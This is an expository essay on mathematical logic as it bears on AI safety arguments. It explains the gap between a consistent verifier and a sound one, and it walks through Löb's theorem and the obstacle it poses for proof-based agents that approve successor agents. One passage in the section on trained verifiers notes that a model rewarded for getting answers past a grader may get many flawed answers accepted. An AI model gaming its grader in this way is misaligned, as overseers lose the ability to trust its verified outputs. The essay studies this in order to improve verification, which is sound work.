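# Safety arguments that assume a verifier is sound when it is only known to be consistent

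## What it means for a verifier to be consistent or sound

A verifier is anything that accepts or rejects a claim on which a safety argument relies. It can be a logic, a program, a trained model or a person. Many arguments that an AI system is safe contain one. An agent may use a theorem prover and act only on plans it can prove harmless. Engineers may certify a controller with a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs line by line. A company may have one language model grade the work of another. The safety argument in each case includes the step "the verifier accepted this claim, so the claim is true", which is only as reliable as the verifier.

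People commonly infer that a claim is true because a verifier accepted it, and they support this inference by saying that the verifier is consistent or that it is sound. A verifier is consistent if it never accepts both a claim and its denial, and sound if it accepts only true claims. Soundness justifies the inference, but consistency does not justify it for every kind of claim, because a consistent verifier can still accept falsehoods. Mathematical logic defines both properties exactly and has a short example of a theory that is consistent but wrong.

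### Theories, proofs and truth

The simplest verifier to reason about is a formal theory, which consists of axioms and rules of inference. Under the standard definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, an algorithm must be able to decide whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step follows a rule. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A computer can therefore check any proposed proof, but if the theory includes a reasonable amount of arithmetic, no computer can decide in general whether a statement has a proof.

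Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the usual theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its axioms cover zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication. They also include induction, the principle that if 0 has some property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. PA has one induction axiom for each property that a formula of its language can express, so it has infinitely many axioms, but a computer can easily recognise them.

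A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent theory is useless as a verifier, since in classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction. Consistency depends only on which strings the rules produce, so one can define it without giving the symbols any meaning, as Chow (2018) points out in *The Consistency of Arithmetic*.

Under the standard interpretation of PA's language, the variables range over the natural numbers, "+" and "×" mean addition and multiplication, and every sentence is either true or false. A theory is sound if every sentence it proves is true under this interpretation. Sound theories are consistent, because a sentence and its negation cannot both be true. The usual reason for thinking PA consistent is that it is sound, since its axioms are true of the natural numbers and its rules of inference preserve truth.

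Chow illustrates why anyone who relies on proofs should care about truth. Suppose a computer searches for positive whole numbers a and b with a² = 2b². Nearly everyone takes the proof that √2 is irrational as a guarantee that the search will never succeed. Someone who regards proofs purely as permitted manipulations of symbols is not entitled to that guarantee. He can observe that mathematicians predict the outcome of such searches remarkably well, but he can't explain why. Chow calls this puzzle the "unreasonable soundness of mathematics". Someone making a safety argument likewise predicts what a machine will do from a string of symbols that passed a check.

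### Three claims about one program

Suppose a program controls a robot in a warehouse. It receives numbered requests, works on each one and sends back a movement plan. The program is deterministic, so a computer can work out what it is doing at any step m of any request n. Its owners might want to know three things.

The program never fails. For every n and m, the program is not in a bad state at step m of request n, where a bad state might be one in which it sends the robot into an aisle full of people. This is a Π1 claim: every number passes some mechanical test. (That the claim mentions two numbers makes no difference, since one number can code a pair.)

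Let request 0 be the order to shut down. The claim "the program eventually stops" means that, for some m, the program has stopped by step m of request 0. This is a Σ1 claim because it has the form "some number passes a mechanical test."

"The program answers every request" is a Π2 claim. It means that for every n there is an m such that the program has answered request n by step m. The Π means that the claim begins with "for every" (Σ is used when it begins with "there is"), and the 2 is the number of alternating blocks of "for every" and "there is".

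The three claims differ in what a finite run of the program can confirm or refute. If the program ever enters a bad state, it does so after finitely many steps, so a long enough run will refute the Π1 claim. If the program stops, a long enough run will confirm the Σ1 claim. But no finite run can refute a false Σ1 claim, because a program that never stops looks the same during that run as one that stops later. A finite run can neither confirm nor refute a Π2 claim.

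Claims like these are as much about arithmetic as about software. Aaronson's *PHYS771 Lecture 3*, on Gödel and Turing, gives the example of a program that tests 4, 6, 8 and so on, and halts if it finds an even number that is not the sum of two primes. The program halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false.

Safety can require more than Π1 claims. In *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, Manna and Pnueli (1990) classify requirements on a running program by when a good thing must happen: always, at least once, infinitely often, or permanently from some point on. They work with infinite sequences of states rather than arithmetical formulas, but for a program whose steps are computable, the "always" and "at least once" classes match the Π1 and Σ1 claims above. Their example of a faulty specification requires that no two processes use a shared resource at once but omits the requirement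 that each process get its turn. A program that never lets any process use the resource meets that specification. Similarly, a warehouse program may never fail and yet ignore every request, including the order to shut down.

### A consistent theory that proves a falsehood

Gödel showed how to code formulas and proofs as numbers, so that a theory of numbers can express facts about proofs. Because a computer can check proofs, "x codes a PA proof of 0 = 1" is a mechanical test on x. The statement that no number passes it is a Π1 claim, which logicians write Con(PA) and read as "PA is consistent". Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that no consistent theory F containing elementary arithmetic proves Con(F). (Löb's theorem, a close relative, limits what a theory can prove about the truth of its own theorems.)

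Aaronson derives the result from a program P that searches through all the proofs in F for a proof that P halts or a proof that P runs forever. If it finds a proof that it halts, it goes into an endless loop. If it finds a proof that it runs forever, it halts. Either discovery would make F inconsistent, because F could also prove what P actually does by tracing its computation up to that point. So if F is consistent, P searches forever. One can formalise this reasoning inside F, so if F proved its own consistency, it would also prove that P runs forever. P would then find that proof and halt, which would make F inconsistent.

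Adding the single axiom "PA is inconsistent", the negation of Con(PA), to PA gives a theory T. If T were inconsistent, PA would refute the added axiom and so prove Con(PA), and by Gödel's theorem PA would itself be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, T is too. Yet T proves that PA is inconsistent, which is false. The logician Solovay (2004), in *PA is consistent*, gave this theory in reply to the exercise "Can a consistent theory prove a false sentence?" For anyone who doubts that PA is consistent, he added that the example can use Robinson's Q instead, a very weak theory with seven axioms and no induction. The argument then needs only primitive recursive arithmetic, which logicians often treat as beyond serious dispute.

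Let Search be the program that checks every finite string of symbols in order and halts if it finds a PA proof of 0 = 1. "PA is inconsistent" is equivalent to "Search halts", so T proves that Search halts. But if PA is consistent, Search runs forever, and a verifier that used T would accept a false Σ1 claim based on a very short proof.

Suppose the warehouse program, when ordered to shut down, first runs Search and cuts power to the motors when Search finishes. T proves that the program eventually stops, but it never does, because Search never finishes. If the program ran Search before answering each request, T would prove that it answers every request, when it answers none. No engineer would write such a routine on purpose, but both proofs are correct by the rules of T, and T is consistent, so no contradiction will ever reveal the error.

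T proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1, although no such number exists. T also contains PA, which proves by calculation, for each particular number n, that n does not code such a proof. These results do not make T inconsistent, because deriving a contradiction from them would require a single proof using all of the infinitely many negative results, and proofs are finite.

Another theorem of Gödel's, the completeness theorem, guarantees that a consistent theory of this kind has a model, a structure in which all its axioms hold. Any model of T contains a copy of the ordinary numbers and further elements, larger than all of them, that behave as the axioms require. Logicians call such a model nonstandard. One of the further elements satisfies the formula for "codes a PA proof of 0 = 1". The philosopher Pruss (2025) specifies in *Some stuff about models of PA+~Con(PA)* that this element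 encodes such a proof "according to" the model. It corresponds to no real finite derivation, a point that Artemov (2026) also makes in *Provability of Consistency*. Aaronson imagines asking whether the number is greater than 10 to the power 500,000. T proves that it is, and would do so for any other bound one names. But a computer takes its steps one at a time and has taken only an ordinary number of them after any wait, so a robot that is due to stop at a nonstandard step never stops.

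T also proves its own inconsistency, since any contradiction in PA is a contradiction in T. Koskensilta (2006), in *extensions of PA that prove "false" statements*, raises this possibility to correct a common misstatement of Gödel's theorem, that PA proves neither Con(PA) nor its negation. The theorem shows only that PA, if consistent, does not prove Con(PA). A consistent theory can falsely prove itself inconsistent, and ruling this out for PA requires assuming that PA proves no false Σ1 claims.

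Artemov disputes the usual reading of Con(PA). He accepts Gödel's theorem but denies that it stops PA from proving its own consistency. Con(PA) begins "for every x", and PA cannot exclude nonstandard elements from the range of x, so in his view the formula asserts more than Hilbert's original notion of consistency, which concerned actual finite derivations. He replaces it with a series of formulas, one for each n, and constructs a procedure that turns each n into a PA proof that n codes no contradiction, along with a PA proof that the procedure always works. Artemov concedes that a trick procedure would pass this formal test without giving any reason to believe PA consistent, so he also requires a genuine informal argument behind the procedure. Whether or not he is right about Hilbert, the example still holds, because over the ordinary numbers Con(PA) is true exactly when PA is consistent,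 and T proves the negation of Con(PA).

### The properties in order of strength

A theory is Σ1-sound, or 1-consistent, if every Σ1 claim it proves is true. This means that whenever the theory proves that a program halts, the program does halt. T is consistent but not Σ1-sound.

A theory is ω-consistent if there is no formula A such that the theory proves "some number satisfies A" and also proves, for each particular number n, that n does not satisfy A. T is not ω-consistent. Gödel assumed ω-consistency in his first incompleteness theorem, which produces a statement that a theory meeting this assumption neither proves nor refutes. J. Barkley Rosser showed in 1936 that plain consistency was enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents 1-consistency as the special case of ω-consistency in which A is a Σ1 formula.

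For theories in the language of arithmetic that contain at least Q, soundness implies ω-consistency, ω-consistency implies Σ1-soundness, and Σ1-soundness implies consistency. None of these implications reverses. If PA is sound, as nearly everyone believes, we can construct a counterexample to each converse by adding to PA the false axiom that PA lacks one of these properties.

| Property | What it excludes | A theory that has it but lacks the next property down the table |
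|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Proving a statement and its negation | PA plus "PA is inconsistent" |
| Σ1-sound | Proving that a program halts when it never does | PA plus "PA is not Σ1-sound" |
| ω-consistent | Proving that some number satisfies A while refuting A for each particular number | PA plus "PA is not ω-consistent" |
| Sound | Proving anything false of the natural numbers | None: this is the strongest of the four |

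Consistency is enough to ensure that a proved Π1 claim is true, because a false one would have a counterexample that the theory could confirm by calculation, contradicting the proof. Σ1-soundness ensures the same for the other two claims about the warehouse program. "Eventually stops" is a Σ1 claim, so the definition covers it directly. If a Σ1-sound theory proves "answers every request", it also proves for each n that request n gets an answer. Each of these is a Σ1 claim and therefore true, so every request gets an answer.

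The simplest false claims that a theory can prove if it is Σ1-sound but no more than that are Σ2 claims, which have a "there is" followed by a "for every". An example is "there is a point after which the robot never again enters the aisle". Manna and Pnueli call the corresponding class persistence properties, and the theory in the second row of the table proves a falsehood of this form. But many of the properties one would want a program to have are Π1, Σ1 or Π2, and for these the distinction that matters is between consistency and Σ1-soundness. ω-consistency has more historical than practical importance here.

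### Four questions in one

Someone who asks whether a verifier is sound may be asking any of the following.

1. Is the theory consistent?
2. Are its theorems true of the natural numbers?
3. Does the program really check proofs in that theory?
4. Are the axioms true of the machine and the world around it?

Questions 1 and 2 are mathematical, and for PA the answers are about as secure as any in mathematics, though people have doubted them. Chow recounts that in 2010 Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist, asked an audience to take seriously the possibility that PA is inconsistent. About a year later Edward Nelson of Princeton announced a proof of its inconsistency, but withdrew the claim when Daniel Tausk and Terence Tao independently found a fatal error.

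Evidence that a theory is consistent need not be evidence that it is sound. The ordinary proof that PA is consistent relies on PA being true, and so assumes that every arithmetical statement, however complicated, is definitely true or false. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen found a proof that doesn't need this assumption. It uses only very weak arithmetic and the principle that a computable sequence of certain nested finite lists, ordered in a particular way, cannot keep decreasing forever. Someone who suspects that complicated arithmetical statements have no truth value can accept Gentzen's proof, and so believe that PA is consistent without having an opinion on whether it is sound. Every consistency proof assumes something, and Chow remarks that a system which proved its own consistency would hardly reassure a doubter merely because it "vouched for itself". An inconsistent theory also proves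 its own consistency, because it proves every statement.

Question 3 is about software. A proof assistant relies on a core program, the kernel, to decide whether a proof follows the rules. A kernel with a bug may accept a text that is not a proof, even if the theory is sound. The kernel can also be flawless while the theory is unsound. For example, a flawless kernel for T would correctly accept a proof that Search halts.

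As for question 4, a proof that the warehouse robot never enters the aisle must assume something about braking, for instance that the robot stops within half a metre. That assumption may be false on a wet floor. The robot can then roll into the aisle even if the theory is consistent, all its purely numerical theorems are true, and the kernel has no errors. If all of a theory's purely numerical theorems are true, the theory is also consistent, but otherwise a good answer to one of the four questions does little to answer another.

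### Other uses of the word "soundness"

Logicians also call a system of inference rules sound if it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, whatever structure the sentences describe. T's rules are sound in this sense because T uses the same logic as PA, but one of its axioms is false.

Developers of proof assistants usually use "soundness bug" to mean a flaw that lets a user prove False, from which every other proposition follows. In the vocabulary above, this is a failure of consistency, so a person who hunts for such bugs by trying to derive False is testing only for consistency. If the assistant had a false axiom that was consistent with the rest of its theory, every such attempt would fail. In Lean, for example, the axiom could be "Lean's theory without this axiom is inconsistent". "PA is inconsistent" would not work, because Lean's theory is strong enough to prove PA consistent,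 and the axiom would immediately contradict that proof.

In interactive proofs, a verifier with limited computing power exchanges messages with a powerful, untrusted prover. Soundness in this setting is probabilistic. If the claim is false, the verifier accepts with at most some small probability, whatever strategy the prover follows. If a cheating prover succeeds in one round at most half the time, its chance of succeeding in all of twenty independent rounds is below one in a million.

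Machine learning researchers have borrowed this usage for trained verifiers, and they usually call a verifier "sound" if it has a low false acceptance rate, meaning that it accepts a small share of bad candidates. But the bound in an interactive proof holds for every false claim and every possible prover, while a measured rate is an average over the candidates tested. A grader that accepts 2% of the flawed answers in a test set might accept far more of the flawed answers from a model that was rewarded in training for getting answers past that grader. A trained verifier may also be inconsistent, accepting a claim in one wording and its denial in another.

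## The case that consistency is enough for safety claims

Many safety requirements have the form "this never happens". If a theory that contains a little arithmetic proves such a claim about a fully specified program, the claim is true as long as the theory is consistent. The argument goes back to the mathematician David Hilbert, who tried in the 1920s to give all of mathematics a secure foundation by proving it consistent.

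### Hilbert's real and ideal statements

Hilbert was answering critics, chiefly L. E. J. Brouwer and Hermann Weyl, who distrusted ordinary logic when mathematicians applied it to infinite collections. They asked, for example, what justifies the principle that either every number has a given property or some number lacks it, since no one can check every number.

Hilbert (1927), in *The Foundations of Mathematics*, divided mathematical formulas into real and ideal statements. Real statements, mainly numerical equations and inequalities, have content that one can check by calculating. Ideal statements have no such content, and mathematicians add them to keep the rules of logic simple, much as negative numbers simplify arithmetic. Hilbert's only condition for using ideal statements was a proof that they lead to no contradiction.

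For some statements that a system proves, the system's consistency is enough to secure their truth, although Weyl complained that Hilbert wanted to secure "not truth, but the consistency of analysis" (Zach 2007, *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*). Hilbert's lecture gives the argument, using Fermat's last theorem, then unproved, as its example. This is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b, c and p, with p greater than 2, satisfy aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ. Suppose someone proves it using ideal statements, but four particular numbers violate it. Anyone could multiply these numbers out and write the calculation as a formal proof that the two sides are equal. Putting the same numbers into the general theorem gives a formal proof that the two sides are unequal. The system would then be inconsistent, so if it is consistent, no such numbers exist.

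Historians disagree about which statements Hilbert counted as real. Zach thinks he meant only statements without variables, which a calculation can settle, and Tait (2005), in *Hilbert and conservativeness*, reads Hilbert's claims about finitary statements the same way. Raatikainen (2003), in *Hilbert's Program Revisited*, follows the majority in equating the real statements with the Π1 claims. The Fermat argument works for Π1 claims whichever reading is right.

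### Why the Π1 theorems of a consistent theory are true

The modern version of the argument is a short theorem in Smith's textbook *An Introduction to Gödel's Theorems*. Let T be any consistent theory that proves everything Robinson's Q proves, and suppose T proves that every number passes some test A. The test must be bounded, meaning that any "for every" or "there is" inside it ranges only up to a stated limit.

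1. Q gives the right answer to every bounded question about particular numbers. It can work out sums and products, and a statement about every x up to 5 is just six statements joined by "and".
2. Suppose that T's general claim is false. Then some particular number k fails the test.
3. "k fails the test" is a true bounded statement, so Q proves it, and therefore T does too.
4. T also proves "k passes the test", by putting k into the general claim.
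5. T has now proved a statement and its negation, which a consistent theory never does. So the general claim is true.

The converse is immediate, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including false Π1 claims. For theories that contain Q, consistency is therefore equivalent to having only true Π1 theorems. Smith calls this "a really rather remarkable observation", since it lets people use a theory without believing all of it. Assuming, as before, that PA is consistent, even PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" has only true Π1 theorems. It wrongly proves that certain programs halt, but if it proves that the warehouse program never enters a bad state, the program never does.

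The theory does need the arithmetic. A theory whose only axiom is 0 + 0 = 1 is consistent, because nothing else in it fixes what "+" means, yet it proves a false statement.

Assuming consistency is not trivial either. Smith considers the theory obtained by adding Goldbach's conjecture to Q as an axiom. That theory is consistent only if the conjecture is true, so anyone who assumes its consistency has in effect assumed the conjecture. Even careful logicians have proposed foundational systems that turned out to be inconsistent, and Raatikainen mentions examples from Frege, Church, Quine and Curry.

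A sceptic about T can also make the argument from a much weaker theory. Raatikainen cites Georg Kreisel's theorem that if T proves a Π1 claim, then finitary mathematics plus the assumption Con(T) proves it too. Someone who has doubts about infinite sets can therefore let a prover use set theory to find the proof, but rest the safety claim on elementary arithmetic and the assumption that set theory is consistent.

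### What this covers in a program

If the warehouse program ever fails, a single number can encode the request and every step of the computation up to the failure, and checking this record takes only arithmetic. "The program never fails" means that no number encodes such a record, so consistency is enough for this safety claim.

"The program stops within a million steps of the order to shut down" is simpler still. It is a bounded statement, so Q can prove or refute it by calculation, and anyone with a computer can check it by running the program for a million steps. The corresponding general claim, that the program answers every request within a million steps, is Π1.

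The argument fails at step 3 for "the program eventually stops", because if the program runs forever, no finite run of it can confirm this. It also fails there for "the program answers every request". If the program never answers request 7, the counterexample is the number 7, but verifying it would mean waiting forever. To trust a proof of either claim, we need the theory to be Σ1-sound.

### Replacing "eventually" with a time limit

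The owners can often avoid the stronger assumption by asking for a deadline. They can ask for a proof that, for every n, the program answers request n by step 1000 × (n + 1), instead of a proof that it eventually answers every request. The claim is then Π1, because n determines how many steps need to be checked.

Hilbert's school used this device to give existence claims a finitary meaning. Zach's example is Euclid's theorem that for every prime p there is a larger one. "There is a prime larger than p" sets no upper limit on the search, whereas "there is a prime between p + 1 and p! + 1" is finitary because it only abbreviates a finite list of alternatives: p + 1 is prime, or p + 2 is, and so on up to p! + 1.

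Requiring a deadline also exposes the false proof that the program, which searches endlessly for a contradiction in PA, eventually shuts down. PA plus "PA is inconsistent" cannot prove that the program stops within a million steps, or within any other specific number. Each such claim is false and bounded, so the theory refutes it by calculation and could also prove it only if the theory were inconsistent.

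The limit has to be one that people can compute. Suppose the deadline for request n is the output of a second program, B, on input n. "Whenever B outputs a deadline, the warehouse program meets it" is a Π1 claim, but it is trivially true if B runs forever. Nobody doubts that the calculation finishes for an expression such as 1000 × (n + 1) or 2ⁿ. But if the only reason to think that B finishes is a proof in T, the argument needs T to be Σ1-sound after all.

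Engineers can sometimes supply the limit by building in a counter that cuts the power after a fixed number of steps. In other cases, a proof that states no limit still guarantees that one exists. Pona and Joosten (2019), in *The Reduction Property Revisited*, mention a theorem of Charles Parsons about IΣ1, which is PA with induction only for Σ1 properties. The theorem says that primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), a weaker theory, proves every Π2 claim that IΣ1 proves. Zach notes that the functions PRA can prove to be defined for every input are exactly the primitive recursive ones. Roughly, these are the functions a program can compute using loops whose number of repetitions it fixes before each loop starts. So if IΣ1 proves that the program answers every request, some primitive recursive function of n gives a valid deadline for request n.

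Such a deadline may be extremely long, since primitive recursive functions include towers of exponentials. But this hardly helps the case for stronger assumptions. An owner who learns only that a robot will eventually stop has learned very little, since it could stop after the sun has burnt out. Anyone who needs a robot to stop needs it to stop by some time, and a claim with a stated deadline requires only consistency.

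### Reflection principles

Logicians state these levels of trust as axioms. A reflection principle for T is the claim that what T proves is true. The local form consists of the statements "if T proves φ, then φ", one for each sentence φ. The uniform form allows φ to contain a variable, and consists of the statements "for every number x, if T proves φ(x), then φ(x)", one for each such φ. Restricting φ to a class such as Π1 gives a partial reflection principle.

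They are usually compared in elementary arithmetic (EA), which has addition, multiplication, exponentiation, and induction only for bounded properties.

Con(T) is equivalent over EA to reflection for Π1 claims. This follows from a lemma in *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014), by Cordón–Franco, Fernández–Duque and colleagues. The lemma's proof is the five-step argument above, carried out inside a formal theory. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) gives a version for an arithmetic weaker than EA, in which the claims have the form "every number passes a test" and a computer can run the test efficiently.

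1-consistency is equivalent to uniform reflection for Σ1 claims, or Σ1-soundness. Pona and Joosten define a theory as n-consistent if it stays consistent when one adds every true Πn sentence to it. If T proves that a program halts when it doesn't, then "the program never halts" is a true Π1 sentence, and adding it to T produces a contradiction. Conversely, if adding true Π1 sentences to T produces a contradiction, then T refutes their conjunction, and so proves a false Σ1 claim.

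Uniform reflection for Σ1 claims is equivalent to uniform reflection for Π2 claims. *Local reflection, definable elements and 1-provability* (2019) states more generally that reflection for Σn claims covers Πn+1 claims.

The hierarchy continues upwards with the sentences "every Σn-sentence provable in T is true", which Beklemishev (2023) writes as Rₙ(T) in *Reflection algebras and conservativity spectra*. For weak theories, people who do ordinary mathematics already accept all of these sentences. Cordón–Franco and colleagues cite a 1968 result of Kreisel and Azriel Lévy that adding full uniform reflection for PRA to PRA yields exactly PA. They also cite a refinement by Daniel Leivant and Beklemishev, in which reflection for the Σ2 theorems of EA amounts to induction for Σ1 properties (IΣ1). So anyone who accepts IΣ1 has already accepted more than the 1-consistency of EA. The assumption is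 a bigger commitment when T is a strong theory.

| Kind of claim | Assumption that covers all claims of this kind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Consistency | The program stops within a million steps of the order to shut down |
| Π1 | Consistency | The program never enters a bad state |
| Π1, with an explicit time limit | Consistency | The program answers request n by step 1000 × (n + 1) |
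| Σ1 | Σ1-soundness (1-consistency) | The program eventually stops |
| Π2 | Σ1-soundness (1-consistency) | The program answers every request |
| Σ2 | Σ2-soundness (2-consistency) | From some point on, the robot never enters the aisle |

All the rows assume that the theory contains EA. A stated limit helps in the last row too, because "after step 10,000, the robot never enters the aisle" is a Π1 claim.

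### Hilbert's method would have given more

Hilbert officially asked only for consistency, but Kripke (2021) points out in *The Collapse of the Hilbert Program* that Hilbert's method of proving it would have established 1-consistency. Hilbert replaced "there is" and "for every" with terms of the form εxA(x), each of which stands for some number that satisfies A if there is one, and for an arbitrary number otherwise. He planned to take any proof and replace these terms with ordinary numbers so that every line became a true calculation, which would mean that no proof could end in 0 = 1.

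Zach describes the simplest case, a proof with a single such term. The procedure first replaces the term with 0. If all the relevant lines are then true, the procedure ends. If one is false, some other number in the proof satisfies A and 0 does not, so the procedure uses that number instead. With terms nested inside other terms the procedure becomes very complicated, and Hilbert's followers hoped to show that it always finishes.

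Kripke observes that such a procedure does more than rule out a proof of 0 = 1. Given a proof that some number passes a mechanical test, it would find a number that passes. All provable Σ1 and Π2 claims would therefore be true.

He also shows that the system could not prove this about itself. Consider the statement that for every proof x of a Π2 claim "for every u there is a v such that B(u, v)", there is a proof y of B(x, n) for some particular number n. This statement is itself Π2. Suppose that a 1-consistent system proves it, and let p be the number of the proof. The statement then applies to its own proof, so there is a proof of one of its instances, for p and some number n. Take the proof of this kind with the smallest number. The instance it proves is true, so n is also the number of a proof of this kind. But under any standard coding a proof has a larger number than the numbers mentioned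 in it, so n is smaller than the smallest such number, which is impossible. Anyone who had worked through Hilbert's plan in detail could have found the obstacle without Gödel's self-referential sentence, though Kripke's version uses Gödel's numbering of proofs.

Kripke adds that the proofs logicians found of PA's consistency, beginning with Gentzen's in 1936, in fact prove its 1-consistency. This narrows the practical difference between the two assumptions, because someone who trusts PA on the basis of Gentzen's proof can also trust its Σ1 and Π2 theorems. Assuming only consistency matters more for theories that have no comparable proof, such as full set theory, and for theories to which someone has added axioms without checking that they are true.

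### Where the argument stops

The five steps work only if T can calculate the counterexample. T can calculate what a program does, but not how a wheel grips a wet floor. A consistent T with a false axiom about braking or the processor can therefore prove a false conclusion about the robot that looks like a Π1 sentence.

Part of the remedy is to include the assumption in the claim: for every finite sequence of sensor readings in which the robot stops within half a metre of each braking command, the robot stays out of the aisle. If the readings are numbers with a fixed number of digits, this is a Π1 claim about the program, so the verifier's consistency is enough to trust a proof of it. Whether real readings satisfy the condition must then be checked by measuring the robot's stopping distance.

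Claims about probabilities need more care, because a small change in wording can take them out of Π1. Suppose the program flips fair coins, and one can calculate the exact probability that it fails within any given number of steps. "The probability that it ever fails is at most 1%" is Π1, because it means that for every m, the probability of failure by step m is at most 1%. With "less than 1%" instead, the claim as it stands is Σ2, because it means that there is some figure below 1% that the probability of failure by step m never exceeds. Naming the figure makes the claim Π1 again. "The program stops with probability 1" is Π2, because it means that for every margin, however small, there is a step by which the probability of having stopped is within that margin of 1.

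Claims about all possible attackers vary in the same way. "No sequence of requests can make the robot enter the aisle" is Π1, even though there are infinitely many possible attackers, because any successful attack uses finitely many requests, which one number can code. "Whatever requests an attacker keeps sending, the robot eventually returns to its dock" in general lies outside the whole hierarchy of Σn and Πn, because an attacker can go on forever and no number codes an arbitrary infinite sequence. But if the attacker has only finitely many requests to choose from at each step, one deadline works against all attackers whenever the claim is true, so the claim is Σ1. Claims that one course of action is better than every alternative, such as those that the self-rewriting program called a Gödel machine must prove, may also be higher in the hierarchy.

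The last limit is that the argument assumes T is consistent in order to show that its Π1 theorems are true, and a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency. Cordón–Franco and colleagues note that such a theory cannot prove even the weakest instance of reflection, "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Hilbert hoped to justify strong theories from weaker ones. Kaye, in *Hilbert's Programme*, describes a chain in which finitary mathematics proves the first theory consistent, the first proves the second consistent, and so on. Gödel's theorem rules out the first step, because a finitary theory that cannot prove its own consistency cannot prove the consistency of a stronger theory containing it.

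An engineer can accept this because she believes T is consistent for reasons such as its long use or the plausibility of its axioms, and she applies the argument from outside T. An agent that accepts only what it can prove in T cannot reason from outside T. If it learns that T proves some plan harmless but does not have the proof, it cannot in general conclude that the plan is harmless.

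## The case that proof-based agents need soundness and cannot prove it

A machine that acts only on what it can prove would need to prove that its own theory is sound, and a result Martin Löb published in 1955 rules that out. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) worked out what this means for an agent deciding whether to build another agent like itself. An agent that rewrites its own code faces the same decision, because it is in effect building its replacement. They call such agents "tiling" because each approves a close copy with the same goal, and the copies repeat like tiles.

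### What the parent has to prove

Suppose the controller of the warehouse robot (the parent) reasons in a theory T. Its goal G is that the robot never enters the aisle full of people. The parent performs an action only if it finds a proof in T that the action leads to G. Otherwise it does nothing, which T proves is harmless. One action it can take is to hand the robot over to a child, a program that is better at finding proofs but follows the same rule and uses the same theory.

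The parent can't settle the matter by working out everything the child will do. If it could, the child would be no smarter than the parent, as Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The parent therefore has to reason about all the child's possible actions at once. Write "b → G" for "if the child performs action b, then G holds". The parent's argument, which it must carry out inside T, goes like this:

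1. The child's code lets it perform an action b only after it finds a T-proof of b → G.
2. So, for every b, if the child performs b, then T proves b → G.
3. For every b, if T proves b → G, then b → G is true.
4. So, for every b, if the child performs b, then G holds.
5. If the child does nothing, G holds as well. So building the child leads to G, and the parent may build it.

The parent can prove the first two lines by inspecting the code, and the last two follow by simple logic. Line 3 assumes soundness, since it is a case of the uniform reflection principle for T.

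Designers of such a system use line 3 without much thought. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows this with a slightly different agent, which has a default policy and a clever, untrusted component that suggests improvements. The agent takes a suggestion only if it comes with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The designers believe the theorems of T, so they conclude that the agent will do at least as well as its default. The agent should be able to justify a successor of the same design by the same argument, but to do that it must be able to prove "the theorems of T are true".

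One approval is not enough either, because the child may later want to build a child of its own. The five lines cover this case, since building a grandchild is another action b, but only if the child can complete the argument too. Demski makes the general point in *Understanding Trust* that any property the argument relies on has to carry over from each agent to the next.

### Löb's theorem and its proof

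Let T be a theory containing enough arithmetic, and write Prov(P) for the arithmetical sentence that expresses "T proves P". Löb's theorem is that if T proves Prov(P) → P, then T proves P. So T can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it can already prove P, which makes the implication redundant.

The proof uses three facts about provability:

- If T proves A, then T proves Prov(A), because T can check the proof.
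- T proves that if A → B and A are both provable, then B is provable.
- T proves Prov(A) → Prov(Prov(A)), which is the first fact formalised inside T.

It also uses Gödel's method for constructing sentences that refer to themselves. For any P, there is a sentence L that T proves equivalent to Prov(L) → P. In words, L is "if this sentence is provable, then P". Now assume that T proves Prov(P) → P.

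1. T proves L → (Prov(L) → P), from the way L was constructed.
2. By the first fact, T proves that line 1 is provable.
3. Applying the second fact twice, T proves Prov(L) → (Prov(Prov(L)) → Prov(P)).
4. By the third fact, T proves Prov(L) → Prov(Prov(L)).
5. Lines 3 and 4 together give Prov(L) → Prov(P).
6. The assumption Prov(P) → P turns this into Prov(L) → P.
7. But Prov(L) → P is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
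8. By the first fact, T proves Prov(L).
9. Lines 6 and 8 give P.

The assumption does its work at line 6. Everything before that holds for any P whatever, true or false.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which P is 0 = 1. "If 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to "0 = 1 is not provable", which is Con(T). If T proves Con(T), then by Löb's theorem T also proves 0 = 1.

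Suppose T proves line 3 of the parent's argument. Then, with b → G in place of P, T proves b → G for every action b, including driving straight into the aisle, so the parent's rule would permit anything. In the version with a default policy, Fallenstein and Soares find that T would prove that the new default is the worst of all possible policies. If T is a theory that people have reason to trust, such as ordinary set theory (ZFC), it does not prove line 3, so the parent cannot approve the child, which is called the Löbian obstacle.

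One way around this is to limit the child to proofs up to some fixed length. The parent can then, in principle, check all of these proofs in T, find which statements of the form b → G they establish, and confirm each one, which makes line 3 a theorem of T for these short proofs. This helps very little, because the parent has now done the child's thinking in advance, which the Vingean principle was meant to rule out.

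The proof of Löb's theorem also works for any notion of knowledge or belief that satisfies the three facts, provided the language allows self-reference. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) applies this to the logics that game theorists, computer scientists and philosophers commonly use to model agents, including S4, S5 and KD45. All of these become inconsistent when self-referring sentences are added. S4 and S5 contain the axiom "whatever is known is true", which is line 3 again. KD45, a logic of belief, assumes only that an agent never believes a contradiction, but this is still enough to make it inconsistent.

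### Stronger theories and finite chains

Löb's theorem prevents T from proving reflection for T, but a stronger theory can prove it. Let T+1 be T together with uniform reflection for T, let T+2 be T+1 together with uniform reflection for T+1, and so on. A parent that uses T+1 can prove line 3 for a child that uses T, and so can build the child.

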